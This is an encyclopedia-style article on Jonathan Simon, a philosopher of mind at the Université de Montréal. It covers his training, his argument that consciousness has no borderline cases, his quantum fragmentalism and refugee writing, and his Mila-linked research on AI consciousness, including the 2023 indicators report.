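# Jonathan Simon, philosopher of mind at the Université de Montréal: career and work on consciousness

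## Education, appointments and fields of research

Jonathan A. Simon is a philosopher of mind and an associate professor of philosophy at the Université de Montréal. Most of his work is about what sort of thing consciousness is, how it fits into the physical world and, since about 2021, whether an AI system could have it. He also writes on other parts of metaphysics and on the law of refugees and citizenship.

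Several other academics share his name, including a law professor at Berkeley who writes about prisons and a neuroscientist, listed in the University of Maryland's *Faculty Directory*, who studies how the brain processes speech. Philosophie.ch, a Swiss philosophy portal, credits the Montréal philosopher with a 2012 handbook chapter called "Chemistry and Pharmacy". Its subject is unlike that of the philosopher's other papers, and a historian of pharmacy with the same name more likely wrote it.

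### Training and posts

Simon majored in philosophy and minored in mathematics at Columbia University in New York. He then moved to Leipzig, where the Institute for Formal Ontology and Medical Information Science (IFOMIS) was then based, and worked on logic and on ways of representing knowledge for computers. In building a medical database, ontology means deciding what kinds of things there are (patients, organs, diseases, episodes of a disease) and how they relate, in terms exact enough for a computer to draw inferences from them. Simon wrote two papers (2007 and 2011) with Barry Smith, the philosopher who directed the institute. In 2023 he reviewed an argument by Smith and Jobst Landgrebe that machine intelligence is impossible.

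Simon received his PhD from New York University in May 2012. On PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he lists his advisors as Paul Boghossian, Sharon Street, and two prominent philosophers of consciousness, Ned Block and David Chalmers. In his dissertation, *The Sharp Contour of Consciousness*, he argued that the word "conscious" is not vague, and that this is a problem for some versions of materialism.

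Simon held three postdoctoral posts after his work at NYU. By October 2012, five months after his doctorate, he was at the Australian National University's Centre for Consciousness. He also held a Mellon fellowship at Tulane University in New Orleans, but his profiles don't list its dates. He then returned to NYU, where he was a postdoctoral associate in the philosophy department and a research fellow of two projects, the Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness and a programme on space, time and consciousness, until the summer of 2019.

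The date of his appointment in Montréal is less certain. In September 2018 the department advertised a tenure-track post for a specialist in philosophy of mind, artificial intelligence, technology or metaphysics (Université de Montréal, *Assistant Professor*, 2018). The fields and timing fit Simon, but no public record links him to that post. His public profiles don't give the date of his promotion either. Centro Einaudi, a research centre in Turin, describes him as an assistant professor, and its journal published a paper of his in 2023. If the centre wrote the profile for that issue, he was promoted in 2023 or later. In Montréal he also belongs to a research centre on ethics and an inter-university group on normativity, the study of what people ought to do or believe.

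### Five terms, and Simon's property dualism

A creature has *phenomenal consciousness* if there is something it is like to be it. Someone who bites into a lemon tastes sourness. An acidity meter dipped in the lemon also detects the acid, but presumably there is nothing it is like to be the meter.

*Materialists* think that consciousness is nothing over and above the physical. They often compare it with heat. Once the molecules of a gas are moving fast enough, the gas is hot, and nobody has to add the heat separately. Materialists think pain is related to activity in the nervous system in some similar way.

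*Property dualists* disagree, but they don't posit a soul. They accept one kind of substance and deny that all of its properties are physical. When a person is in pain, her brain is a single object that has physical properties, such as mass and electric charge, and also the property of hurting. A property dualist thinks that a complete list of the brain's physical properties would leave out the hurting. Chalmers holds a view of this kind. In Mindscape's *David Chalmers on Consciousness, the Hard Problem, and Living in a Simulation*, the physicist Sean Carroll introduces him as a naturalist who doesn't believe in a disembodied mind but thinks that nature contains mental properties alongside the physical ones.

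*Computational functionalists* think that the right computational organisation makes a system conscious. They would expect silicon chips that reproduced the whole computation of a human brain to have experiences. Block has long opposed this family of views. Carroll, introducing him on Mindscape, sums up his position as the claim that consciousness involves more than inputs and outputs. One can infer little about a philosopher's view of machines from his property dualism, because a property dualist need not side with Block. Chalmers, for example, thinks that conscious properties are not physical, but also that laws of nature tie them to functional organisation, so a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious.

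The fifth term, *moral patient*, comes from ethics and means a thing whose interests count morally for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient because kicking it wrongs the dog itself, whereas kicking a bicycle may wrong its owner but not the bicycle.

During his NYU years, Simon was interviewed for The Consciousness Podcast's *Immortality of the Soul, Property Dualism and More with Jonathan Simon* (2018). The host said that Simon describes himself as a property dualist and asked what that means. The show notes also list questions on panpsychism (the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature), on measuring consciousness and on whether it could outlast the body, but include none of the answers. They are decent evidence that Simon accepted the property dualist label in March 2018, though they don't give his reasons.

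He does not seem to have renewed or withdrawn the label in print since. The closest thing to a sign that his view has changed is *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (2024), which he wrote with Xu Ji, Yoshua Bengio and others. They present their model as a step towards a fully physicalist account of how rich experience is and how poorly words capture it. A property dualist could accept such an account, even though it sounds materialist, because explaining why words fail to capture experience need not explain why there is any experience at all, and the group grants that the model may leave part of that question open.

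### Early papers on objects, time and quantum mechanics

Simon's first papers had little to do with consciousness. *How to Be a Bicategorialist* appeared in 2004 in the proceedings of a conference on formal ontology, and its title comes from a debate then active at IFOMIS, where researchers built a "bi-categorial" ontology. One of its two basic categories holds things that persist through time, such as a patient or a kidney, and the other holds processes that unfold over time, such as an infection or an operation. A database that confuses the two will produce wrong inferences, because a kidney that fails on Tuesday can still exist and work on Friday, after the episode of failure has ended.

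An old dispute about persistence lies behind that practical distinction, and Simon took it up in *Is Time Travel a Problem for the Three-Dimensionalist?* (2005). Three-dimensionalists think that an object is wholly present at every moment it exists. Four-dimensionalists think that it stretches through time much as a road stretches through space, so that only one temporal part of it is in the room at noon. The philosopher Theodore Sider had argued that time travel favours the four-dimensionalists. Suppose a woman travels back to visit her younger self, and sits while the girl stands. Four-dimensionalists can say that one temporal part of her is sitting and another is standing, but for three-dimensionalists a single, wholly present person is both sitting and standing at the same moment.

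Simon thought that Sider had found a real difficulty but misdescribed it. He argued that the challenge fails as Sider put it, and that if it succeeded, it would also defeat a wide class of four-dimensionalist positions, including Sider's own. He then set out what he took to be the real problem that time travel poses for three-dimensionalism. Time travel may not be essential to the puzzle. Magnus's unpublished draft *How sitting in a café might be metaphysically as problematic as time travel* considers cases in which a person is simultaneous with her own past and future selves even though nobody travels through time.

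*Fragmenting the Wave Function* (2018) is more ambitious, and other philosophers have examined it closely. In it, Simon applies fragmentalism, a theory of time that Kit Fine introduced in 2005, to quantum mechanics. Lipman (2015), in *On Fine's fragmentalism*, defines the theory as the view that reality is not unified and includes incompatible facts in different fragments. For example, if Socrates sits at one moment and stands at another, both facts belong to reality, but they do not "co-obtain", meaning that no single fragment contains them both.

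Quantum mechanics has a puzzle of a similar shape. An electron can be in a superposition of two opposite spins, which physicists write as

$$|\psi\rangle = c_1|{\uparrow_z}\rangle + c_2|{\downarrow_z}\rangle$$

The arrows stand for spin up and spin down along one axis, and the coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ fix how likely a measurement is to give each result. Simon proposed to read the formula literally: the same electron has both up-spin and down-spin, but these two states of affairs do not co-obtain. Physicists and philosophers often speak loosely of the "branches" of a quantum state; for Simon, "a branch is a fragment". He called his position conservative realism. It holds that the quantum state completely describes the system, and that a superposition rests on its terms, which rest on local facts about the system's parts.

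Iaquinto and Calosi (2020), in *Is the world a heap of quantum fragments?*, raise two difficulties. One concerns the sign between the terms. Change the plus to a minus and the state still has an up term and a down term, but it is a different state with different predictions. With equal coefficients, the plus version is an electron with spin up along another axis, $x$, and the minus version is one with spin down along $x$. A list of the fragments "up along $z$" and "down along $z$" cannot tell the two apart. Simon could add a further fragment for the spin along $x$. The same trouble returns with pairs of particles, though, where the states

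$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|{\downarrow}\rangle_1|{\downarrow}\rangle_2 \pm |{\uparrow}\rangle_1|{\uparrow}\rangle_2\big)$$

again differ only in sign. What separates them looks like a fact about the pair as a whole, and conservative realism was supposed to do without such facts.

Their main objection is about interference. If physicists fire electrons one at a time at a barrier with two slits, the hits on the screen behind it gradually build up into bands. Write $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the chance of a hit at some point with only one slit or only the other open. With both open the chance is

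$$P_{12} = P_1 + P_2 + 2\sqrt{P_1P_2}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the phase difference between the two parts of the wave. Where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are equal, the last term can double the plain sum or cancel it to nothing. Iaquinto and Calosi conclude that the two terms of the superposition interact. Facts in different fragments cannot interact, they argue, because things have to obtain together in order to act together. So the terms are not facts in different fragments.

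Simon might restrict his account to cases of decoherence, in which a system becomes entangled with its surroundings and interference mostly disappears. Iaquinto and Calosi answer that a small interference term often survives, and that fragmentalism in any case requires that the terms *cannot* interact, not just that they do not. Roberto Loss suggested to them that incompatible facts might instead obtain together at some derivative level, though never at the fundamental one. They reply that someone would first have to say what the levels are.

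Iaquinto and Calosi regard interference as the more serious of the two problems, but that ranking is open to question. Their argument requires the terms of a superposition to "interact" in the strict sense of jointly producing an effect, and the formula alone does not establish that they do. The problem about signs does not need this premise, because two states with the same terms yield different predictions and a fragmentalist owes some local account of the difference. Despite their objections, Iaquinto and Calosi call Simon's paper "celebrated". They have also kept working on the wider theory, and wrote *Fragmentalism* (2025) with Loss.

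### Refugees

One of Simon's early publications is outside metaphysics. While in Canberra, he wrote *Boat Migrants to Australia Deserve Their Refugee Rights* (2012) with Christian Barry, who directed a centre for moral and political theory at the same university. It appeared in Policy Innovations, a digital magazine of the Carnegie Council, under the byline "John Simon", though the Carnegie Council lists it under Jonathan Simon. The Australian government had begun to detain asylum seekers indefinitely in tents on the Pacific island of Nauru, and politicians of both main parties accused people who came by boat of jumping a queue.

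Barry and Simon reply that there is no queue. People in a queue agree to receive a good in the order in which they started waiting. Refugee camps do not work this way. In the previous year, rich and poor countries together had resettled fewer than 1 per cent of more than 10 million eligible refugees, and time spent waiting did not determine who was resettled.

The harder objection concerns the annual cap on refugee visas, then 13,750. Under a cap, each person who arrives by boat and gets asylum takes a place from someone in a camp. Barry and Simon accept this but deny that it is a wrong. Refugees received less than a tenth of Australia's permanent visas that year, so the shortage of places was the government's choice. Barry and Simon also compare people who flee by boat to someone who dives out of the way of a bullet. Diving is permissible even if another person is standing behind, but pulling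 that person in front as a shield is not. They defend the refugees' conduct but leave many policy questions open. They agree that the dangers of the voyage are a good reason to discourage it, but object to imprisoning people for having made it.

Simon returned to refugee law a decade later with a 2023 paper, listed on PhilPeople and written with Heather Alexander, *Those Fleeing States Destroyed by Climate Change Are Convention Refugees*. Its title refers to the 1951 Refugee Convention, which he and Barry had also relied on. He now co-directs the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, and he and Alexander write most of its blog, *Future of Citizenship*, which covers citizenship law and AI.

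## His argument that consciousness has no borderline cases

Simon wrote his doctoral dissertation about the word "conscious". He thinks that the word, in the sense of phenomenal consciousness, is not vague. A word is vague if it has *borderline cases*, as most everyday words do. "Bald" is vague because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and nobody could settle the matter by counting their hairs.

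In *The Sharp Contour of Consciousness* he added that phenomenal consciousness is, in a fairly weak sense, a joint in nature. Philosophers use that phrase for a division that exists whether or not anyone draws it, such as the one between gold and lead, unlike the line between hills and mountains, which people could have drawn almost anywhere. His challenge to materialism rests on both claims. The physical world mostly changes by small steps. Brains grow cell by cell, and nervous systems range gradually from simple to complicated. If consciousness is just some physical feature of brains, one would expect it to appear gradually too, with borderline cases in which it is neither clearly present nor clearly absent.

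### Dim lights are still on

In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon (2016) compares consciousness to a light. A lamp may be bright or dim, but if it gives off any light at all, it is on. Likewise, experience can be intense or faint, close to waking or close to dreaming, but if there is any experience at all, there is consciousness.

Simon accepts that consciousness comes in degrees of intensity, but he denies that the sentence "she is conscious" comes in degrees of truth. The adjectives "tall" and "bent" illustrate the difference. To be tall, a man needs *enough* height, and since nobody can say exactly how much is enough, "he is tall" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false. A rod needs only *some* bend to be bent, so one rod can be more bent than another although both are plainly bent. Simon thinks "phenomenally conscious" works like "bent", in that any amount of consciousness is sufficient.

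His claim is also limited to whether a creature is conscious at a given moment. He accepts that it can be vague whether someone was conscious for most of an hour. It can also be vague whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, since there is a sensation either way.

### The argument from zombies

Plenty of philosophers feel the pull of the light comparison, including some who think it misleading. Simon wanted an argument for it, and the one he published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2017 has this shape:

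1. Every borderline case of a word has a *positive characterization*: a true description that shows a sufficiently competent speaker what makes the case borderline.
2. No purely physical description is a positive characterization of a borderline case of "phenomenally conscious".
3. No other description is one either.
4. So "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases.

Premise 1 is the Positive Characterization Thesis. Suppose Al is 5'10" and stands in a roomful of European men of ordinary size. He is a borderline case of "tall", and his height explains why. Anyone who has mastered the word and believes that Al is 5'10" should treat the question of whether he is tall as borderline, perhaps by withholding judgement. In some contexts, an income of about $200,000 a year does the same for "rich". The description "borderline case of 'tall'" is also true of Al, but it isn't a positive characterization,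 because it says that he is a borderline case without explaining why.

Simon bases the thesis on the claim that ordinary speakers can notice vagueness. He contrasts vagueness with a sceptical puzzle of Saul Kripke's, in which nothing settles exactly what "plus" means. If Kripke is right, "plus" is indeterminate, but most people wouldn't call it vague, because no one could reasonably expect competent speakers to notice the problem.

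Competent speakers do disagree about which cases are borderline, though. A mixture of three parts water and one part lookalike chemical may be a borderline case of "water" if the word names one particular substance, but not if it covers anything watery, and reasonable people differ over which it does. Simon answers that the thesis requires only that the rules for using "water" settle whether the mixture is a borderline case, not that every speaker know how they settle it.

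Premise 2 draws on the idea of a *zombie*, an imagined being that is physically identical to a conscious one but has no experience. It would pull its hand from a flame and complain of pain, but feel nothing. Chalmers argues that because zombies are conceivable, they are possible, and that materialism is therefore false. Materialists often reply that people can conceive of things that are not possible. Simon needs only the claim that zombies are conceivable, not that they are possible. He takes their conceivability to mean that nobody could work out the facts about experience from the physical facts by reasoning alone.

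He strengthens this into what he calls the Deep Gap Principle. Imagine someone who has mastered every relevant word. Give her any set of physical truths, $R$, together with all the rules of usage, $N$, and let her suppose, $S$, that the attitudes suited to borderline cases suit nothing else. According to the principle, she still could not rule out that everything is determinately a zombie:

$$R \wedge N \wedge S \;\nRightarrow\; \text{not everything is determinately a zombie}$$

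Suppose that $R$ includes a positive characterization of a borderline case of "phenomenally conscious". By definition, under the rules she should then take the borderline attitude towards the creature in question, and with $S$ she could deduce that it is a borderline case. Since a borderline case is not determinately a zombie, she could also deduce that the creature is not determinately a zombie. The principle excludes that deduction, so $R$ contains no such characterization.

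If this argument works, it rules out most of the borderline cases that philosophers have proposed. Simon lists brains whose neurons drift steadily apart while tiny devices keep them in contact, signals only just strong enough to reach the rest of the brain, patients in increasingly severe vegetative states, and fish and slugs. However detailed the physical description of any of these cases, reasoning alone cannot show that it doesn't describe a perfect zombie.

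Michael Antony had defended the same conclusion in 2006 and 2008, arguing that the concept of consciousness has no material elements by which cases could be ordered, as heads can be ordered by their amount of hair. Simon thinks this premise is too strong. Someone might hold that conscious beings must by definition be fairly complex, in which case they could be ordered by complexity. Simon's own argument allows for this, because a system of any complexity could still conceivably be a zombie. In a 2014 chapter, *What is Acquaintance with Consciousness?*, Simon had also rejected a quicker argument by Philip Goff, on the ground that even if the concept of consciousness acquaints us with consciousness itself, this doesn't settle whether the word is vague.

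Premise 3 covers descriptions that are not purely physical, and Simon considers the candidates one by one. Some say that a case is vague without showing that it is. Others depend on a second borderline case, which also has to be described. For example, if a patient definitely either feels pain or feels nothing, and it is vague whether she feels pain, then it is vague whether she is conscious, but someone still has to characterize the borderline case of pain. The most appealing candidates are ordinary experiences such as drifting off to sleep, or Michael Tye's example of a listener in an experiment who hears quieter and quieter sounds until she can't tell whether she heard one. Simon replies that each of these fits just as well with a sharp cut-off that nobody can locate.

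This is the least secure part of the argument, as he more or less admits. He has no general principle that excludes every such description, only a survey of those in the literature. He also makes one exception, for Russellian monism, the view that physics describes matter's structure and behavior but not the inner nature that would explain consciousness. If that view is right, future concepts of that inner nature might supply the missing characterizations, which would show that "phenomenally conscious" was vague all along.

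### Schwitzgebel's defence of the grey zone

The most direct reply comes from Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and one of Simon's co-authors on a report about AI consciousness. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) starts from four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems, or some systems fall in between. He sets the first two aside as highly counterintuitive and argues against the sharp line.

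Simon points out that on most scientific theories, consciousness depends on something that comes in degrees. Global workspace theorists, for example, think that information becomes conscious when it is widely available across the brain, and there is no exact amount of sharing at which one would expect experience to switch on. Experience might still switch on abruptly, as water turns to ice, but freezing changes many things at once. When people fall asleep, go under anaesthesia or grow from a fetus into an infant, there is no single moment at which everything changes together. If consciousness switches on while memory, attention and behaviour barely change, it seems to make very little difference to anything.

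Schwitzgebel also considers a gentler version, the "Luminous Penny View", which is closer to Simon's picture of the dim light. Having one cent is different from having nothing, even though it buys almost nothing, and the simplest conscious creatures may likewise have only a tiny amount of experience. But such creatures are hard to find. A lizard has complex eyesight, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than one grey dot. The same applies to ants and snails. Looking for simpler candidates leads towards thermostats, and so towards panpsychism.

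Schwitzgebel's argument assumes a broadly naturalistic view of consciousness, which he acknowledges Simon might prefer to give up, so it does not refute Simon. Both think that a naturalistic view fits badly with a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious. Schwitzgebel therefore rejects the line, whereas Simon's dissertation keeps it and gives up naturalism. A property dualist can also suppose that a basic law of nature sets an exact threshold for consciousness. That threshold would look arbitrary, as the values of many physical constants do.

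To answer the argument, Schwitzgebel has to explain why borderline consciousness seems so hard to imagine. He had already offered an explanation in a 2021 blog post, *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness*. He argues that people want to know what a borderline state would be like, but there is nothing it is determinately like. Similarly, someone looking through a filter that shows only clearly bald men would never see a borderline case, even if there were some.

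That is a good answer to the bare intuition, but Simon asks for a description, from any angle, that shows why a case is borderline, and this doesn't require imagining a borderline state from the inside. Schwitzgebel's second reply is that Simon moves too quickly from our inability to characterize borderline cases to the conclusion that there probably are none. In 1500, people had poor concepts of gold and life. They may have imagined a smooth range of cases between lead and gold and a sharp line between the living and the dead, which is nearly backwards. Their words still referred to real things. Our concept of consciousness could be just as immature.

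Schwitzgebel expressly declines to challenge the zombie premise, so the dispute is mainly about the Positive Characterization Thesis. He says that with the right theory he could point to a workspace of middling size and call it borderline. By the Deep Gap Principle, no such physical description could be a positive characterization, however good the science. If zombies are conceivable, then, he has to say that a case can be borderline even though mastery of the word "conscious" would never reveal it. That seems a reasonable claim about nature. Simon's thesis is more persuasive about "tall" and "rich", whose borders depend largely on how people use the words, than about a word that may name something whose nature nobody yet knows.

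Simon could reply that Schwitzgebel's middling workspace is indeterminate but not borderline. He uses "borderline case" as a technical term and leaves open that "phenomenally conscious" is indeterminate in some way other than being vague. But materialists could then accept indeterminate cases of consciousness without calling them borderline, and the challenge to them would be much weaker.

Hall also criticizes both Antony and Simon, but on different grounds. Schwitzgebel says the critique rests mainly on the logic of vagueness and on how vagueness relates to claims about knowledge. The derivation of premise 2 seems the natural target, since it moves from what a master of the language could deduce to which cases are borderline.

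### The hard problem of the many

In 2017 Simon published a second paper on consciousness and vagueness, *The Hard Problem of the Many*, which builds on a puzzle that Peter Unger introduced in 1980. A cloud has no sharp edge, so some droplets near its boundary may or may not belong to it. Each way of including some of these and leaving out others gives a slightly different collection with an equally good claim to be the cloud. With $n$ doubtful droplets there are $2^n$ such collections, so twenty doubtful droplets give more than a million. There seem to be either millions of clouds or none where people see one.

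Human bodies, like clouds, have fuzzy edges. At any moment, some atoms in a flake of skin are neither clearly part of a woman nor clearly separate from her. If she is a material thing, then millions of nearly identical material things are sitting in her chair. She is conscious, and they differ from her by only a few atoms, so it is hard to see why they wouldn't be conscious too.

Unger had used this problem against materialism in 2004. Simon's version relies mainly on moral considerations. *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, Segal's 2025 article in *Ergo*, repeats Simon's most striking example. Two patients who need a kidney are alike except that one has a larger body surface. More surface means more doubtful atoms, and so more overlapping conscious beings. If it is better, other things being equal, to relieve the pain of more beings, the surgeon ought to give the kidney to the larger patient.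 This is absurd, and Simon concludes that property dualism may be the best way out. A property dualist can say that, under the laws connecting brains with experience, only one of the overlapping candidates has experience. A materialist has no such extra laws, and the physical differences between the candidates are trivial.

Luke Roelofs replied in 2022 that the moral principle is true only if we count beings that overlap almost completely as one. The surgeon then has one patient on each side, whatever their size. Segal sees no reason to count that way when deciding how to do the most good, and finds it overwhelmingly plausible that each distinct being counts. Roelofs's position is stronger than Segal allows. The overlapping beings share nearly all of a single brain, so perhaps they share a single pain. Someone who thinks that what matters morally is how much pain there is, not how many beings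 feel each pain, can treat both patients alike without denying that those beings exist.

Segal connects the paper to *Vagueness and Zombies*, though it depends less on that work than one might expect. The standard way to avoid concluding that a garden contains millions of overlapping trees is to say that "tree" is vague. Each way of making the word precise picks out exactly one of the overlapping objects, so it is true that there is one tree, although no particular object is definitely it. This solution fails for the mental version of the problem if "conscious" has no borderline cases, and Segal cites Simon's argument as a sophisticated reason to think that it has none. He adds two reasons of his own in case that one fails. One is that consciousness is intrinsic, meaning that whether a thing is conscious doesn't depend on its surroundings. The other is that when someone thinks "I am conscious",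 the word "I" refers to exactly one thing.

Simon could not easily accept all of this support. In a 2021 essay he argued that consciousness depends on the low-entropy state of the early universe, which would make it a highly extrinsic property. Segal also has a broader target, the view that human beings are material objects, which many property dualists share. If, as Segal insists, anything just like a conscious being must itself be conscious, then a law that picks one candidate among millions is no better than any other arbitrary choice.

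Another possible reply is that a single woman with fuzzy boundaries is in the chair, so the vagueness belongs to her and not to any word. Segal argues against this as well. Simon had attacked the same kind of solution in *Indeterminate Comprehension* (2014), where he derived a contradiction from the assumption that each description of the relevant kind has an indeterminate object that fits it.

### The moral case for a definite fact

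In November 2024 Simon gave a talk in Ottawa called "The Moral Case for the Determinacy of Consciousness". The abstract, in Carleton University's *Colloquium Series* (2024), opens with three hard questions: which comatose patients are sentient, whether fish feel pain, and whether robots will suffer. In 2016 he had noted that whether fish and vegetative patients could have a borderline moral status probably depends on whether they are borderline cases of consciousness. In the talk he reasons in the opposite direction, from ethics to the nature of consciousness.

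Simon argues against the view that these creatures are neither determinately conscious nor determinately not, and that this tells us how to treat them. He argues that every version of this view leads to either the wrong verdicts or the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. The wrong reasons, he says, imply that individuals should be treated very differently without suitable differences between them.

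Suppose, for example, that a fish is a borderline case. If borderline creatures count for nothing, a fishing company may do as it likes with them, which seems wrong. If they count for half, the company has a reason to be careful, but a fish then matters much less than an only slightly more complex animal that is definitely conscious. Simon prefers to say that there is a definite fact about whether fish are conscious, and that we are uncertain what it is. If there is a probability $p$ that fish feel pain, and a method of killing them would cause an amount of harm $h$ if they do, the company should treat the method as having an expected harm of $p \times h$. The fish gets some protection because it *may* be conscious, and if it is, its pain counts in full.

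Carleton University's abstract describes this as an argument from a cluster of moral intuitions to the conclusion that there are definite facts about consciousness even in hard cases. Simon's list of papers, which runs to 2024, has no article of that title. The argument doesn't rely on zombies or the Positive Characterization Thesis. It is the closest he has come to answering defenders of the grey zone, though the abstract names none of them.

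The argument assumes that consciousness matters a great deal morally. Peter Carruthers, whose book *Human and Animal Minds* Simon reviewed in 2020, rejects this assumption. He thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether most animals are conscious, and that this is harmless because consciousness isn't what matters. Schwitzgebel could accept the assumption and still resist the argument. Somebody who believes in borderline cases can be just as unsure as Simon about fish, but divide her confidence among three possibilities (conscious, not conscious and in between) instead of two. She would still have to explain how to treat a fish that is in between, but she could agree with Simon that most of the hard cases are hard because of what we don't know.

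## Research with Mila on consciousness in AI systems

Simon's research on AI consciousness got its main funding in 2021. In September, the Université de Montréal was awarded $210,552 for a project on AI consciousness and moral patienthood, on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker (Good Ventures, *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*). In November, another $237,931 went to Mila, the Quebec AI institute, for research on the same subject (Open Philanthropy, *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*). The university and Mila were to work with each other and with the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. The grants, about $448,000 in all, were for postdocs, students, publications and workshops.

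Neither grant announcement names Simon, but he seems to have led the university's side of the work. In December 2021, the University of Montreal advertised a two-year post under his direction, *Postdoctoral Research Fellow, Digital Minds Project*. The advertisement lists the partners as Simon, a group at Mila under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a group at the Oxford institute under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It doesn't name a funder, but the subject and the partners match the grants. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), which Simon co-wrote, also acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support for his work.

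### Why experience is hard to put into words

One of the first papers from the collaboration, *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino et al., 2023), is about human brains. It addresses why experience seems so full of detail and so hard to describe. The final version appeared in the journal *Neuroscience of Consciousness* in March 2024. The acknowledgements list other funders but not Open Philanthropy, so the grants may not have paid for the paper, but six of its eight authors, including Simon and Bengio, also worked on the 2023 report on AI discussed below.

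Their idea is that both features are amounts of information. The *richness* of a type of experience is its Shannon entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions someone would need to ask to find out which experience of that type a person is having:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of each possible experience. The *ineffability* of an experience is the information that goes missing when the brain turns it into something else, such as a memory or a sentence. If $Y$ is the memory or sentence, the ineffability is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Y$:

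$$H(X \mid Y) = H(X) - I(X;Y)$$

The last term is the information that $X$ and $Y$ share.

Suppose a woman glances at a paint chart and sees one of eight shades, all equally likely. Her experience has a richness of 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions pick out one shade in eight. A moment later she can remember only which of four pairs of similar shades it belonged to. That memory holds 2 bits, so 1 bit is lost. She then tells a friend the paint was "reddish" or "bluish", and each word covers four shades. Her report carries 1 bit, so the ineffability of her experience in words is 2 bits.

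Ji and colleagues attribute the first of these losses to the way working memory settles into stable states. They describe the brain's state at any moment as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each neuron. When the brain gets near certain states, called *attractors*, it tends to move towards them and stay there until noise or a new input pushes it out. A Necker cube is a line drawing that could show a cube in either of two positions. People who look at one see one position and then suddenly the other, never a mixture, as one would expect if each position had its own attractor.

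Many paths lead to the same attractor, so knowing where the brain ended up isn't enough to work out how it got there. On global workspace theory, a state has to last around a tenth of a second before other processes, including speech, can use it. Ji and colleagues infer that speech has access to the attractor but not the whole path. If experience depends on the path, people experience more than they can later recall.

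Putting an experience into words loses more information. A sentence of 50 characters, drawn from a set of 256, carries at most 400 bits, while the state of a brain depends on up to about 100 billion neurons. Since the words depend on the attractor, they can't restore information lost between the experience and the attractor. In the paper's notation, where $S$ is the experience, $A$ the attractor and $M$ the message, $H(S \mid M) \ge H(S \mid A)$.

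The model also offers an explanation of a well-known experiment from 1960, in which George Sperling flashed a grid of letters at people for a fraction of a second. They could report about four letters, from whichever row he asked for, but insisted they had seen more. Block, one of Simon's doctoral advisors, argues that people in such cases consciously experience more than they can report. His opponents think that consciousness is no richer than working memory. Ji and colleagues leave the question open, although they find Block's side attractive. They point out that an attractor could carry an estimate of how much detail was lost on the way to it. If so, people could correctly report that there had been more detail without being able to say what it was, whether or not it was ever conscious.

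For communication between two people, Ji and colleagues replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. Entropy is inadequate here because it can't distinguish correlated thoughts from shared ones. Suppose that whenever Alice thinks about tennis, Bob thinks about Beethoven. A statistician could predict Alice's thoughts perfectly from Bob's, so the conditional entropy is zero, but Alice has not conveyed her experience to Bob. The paint chart shows the difference between the two measures. Three bits are enough to identify a shade to someone who already has the chart, but without it the shade has to be specified from scratch, which takes up to 24 bits on an ordinary computer screen, eight each for red, green and blue.

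Bob's own brain does some of the work of the chart. If it resembles Alice's, he already has much of what he needs to reconstruct her experience from her words. Ji and colleagues prove that the ineffability of her experience $s$, for someone with Bob's brain who hears the message $m$, is on average at most

$$H(S \mid m) + K(p_{\text{Alice}} \mid p_{\text{Bob}}) + c$$

The middle term is the length of the shortest program that would turn a description of how Bob's brain behaves into one of how Alice's does, and $c$ is a constant. They conclude that people find it easier to communicate their experiences to those who are like them. The formula doesn't quite show that, because it only sets an upper limit on ineffability. A greater difference between Alice and Bob raises that limit but doesn't necessarily make her experience more ineffable to him. The formula does imply that if Alice's experience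 is much more ineffable to Bob than the message alone would make it, their brains must differ a lot.

They apply this to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black and white room. She seems to learn something when she first sees something red, and Jackson argued that what she learns must be a non-physical fact. Ji and colleagues reply that knowing how a brain responds to red does not enable one's own brain to respond that way. On their account, Mary gains something closer to an ability than to a fact.

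Jackson's side has a good reply, because the model assumes the step in dispute. It includes a function that turns each path through working memory into an experience, and Ji and colleagues deliberately leave open what that function is. A property dualist can take it to be a law of nature without changing the mathematics. *Now is the time*, which seems to refer to this model, takes it to show that much of experience is elusive because of limits on how the brain processes information, not because it lies beyond science. That is a fair reading, at least of the elusiveness.

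The model also can't be used to determine which systems are conscious. Ji and colleagues describe an artificial network that David Sussillo and Omri Barak trained to remember the latest signal, plus or minus, on each of three channels. The network developed $2^3 = 8$ attractors, one for each combination. It too loses information as it settles into an attractor, but hardly anyone would conclude that it has experiences it can't describe.

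### The 2023 report and its fourteen indicators

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023) discusses which AI systems might be conscious. Bostrom had suggested the project to Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, who led it, and Butlin wrote most of the text. Simon was one of 19 authors, along with Bengio, Schwitzgebel and several neuroscientists. All 19 took part in workshops and reviewed drafts. Open Philanthropy supported the work of Simon, Bengio and two other authors, Axel Constant and George Deane.

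Simon and Long summarized the report for the philosophy blog Daily Nous in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*. They say that certainty would require first solving the hard problem of consciousness, so the group aimed for reasonable confidence based on three working assumptions.

They first assume computational functionalism. Simon and Long say that without this assumption there isn't much point in asking about AI consciousness. This is too strong, because someone could think that consciousness takes more than computation and also that some digital machines have whatever else it takes. Simon's 2025 paper with Campero and others in effect makes this correction.

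They add that both materialists and non-materialists can accept the assumption. When a reader objected that computational functionalism was false, Simon pointed in the comments to Chalmers's way of combining it with dualism. Simon, who called himself a property dualist in 2018, could therefore sign the report without changing his mind.

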